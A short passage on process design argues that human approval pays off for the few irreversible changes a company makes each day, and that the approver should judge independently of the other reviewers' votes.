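Human approval is worth requiring for actions that remain irreversible if there are few of them. If 2% of the company's 100 daily changes are irreversible, somebody has to read two a day. A person who catches four out of five bad ones cuts the risk for those changes from 0.1% to 0.02%. This assumes that the person judges independently, so they should see which records the change would affect and decide before learning how the 13 reviewers voted. If the same person had to read all 100 changes, they would soon start to rush and would probably follow the reviewers' vote.
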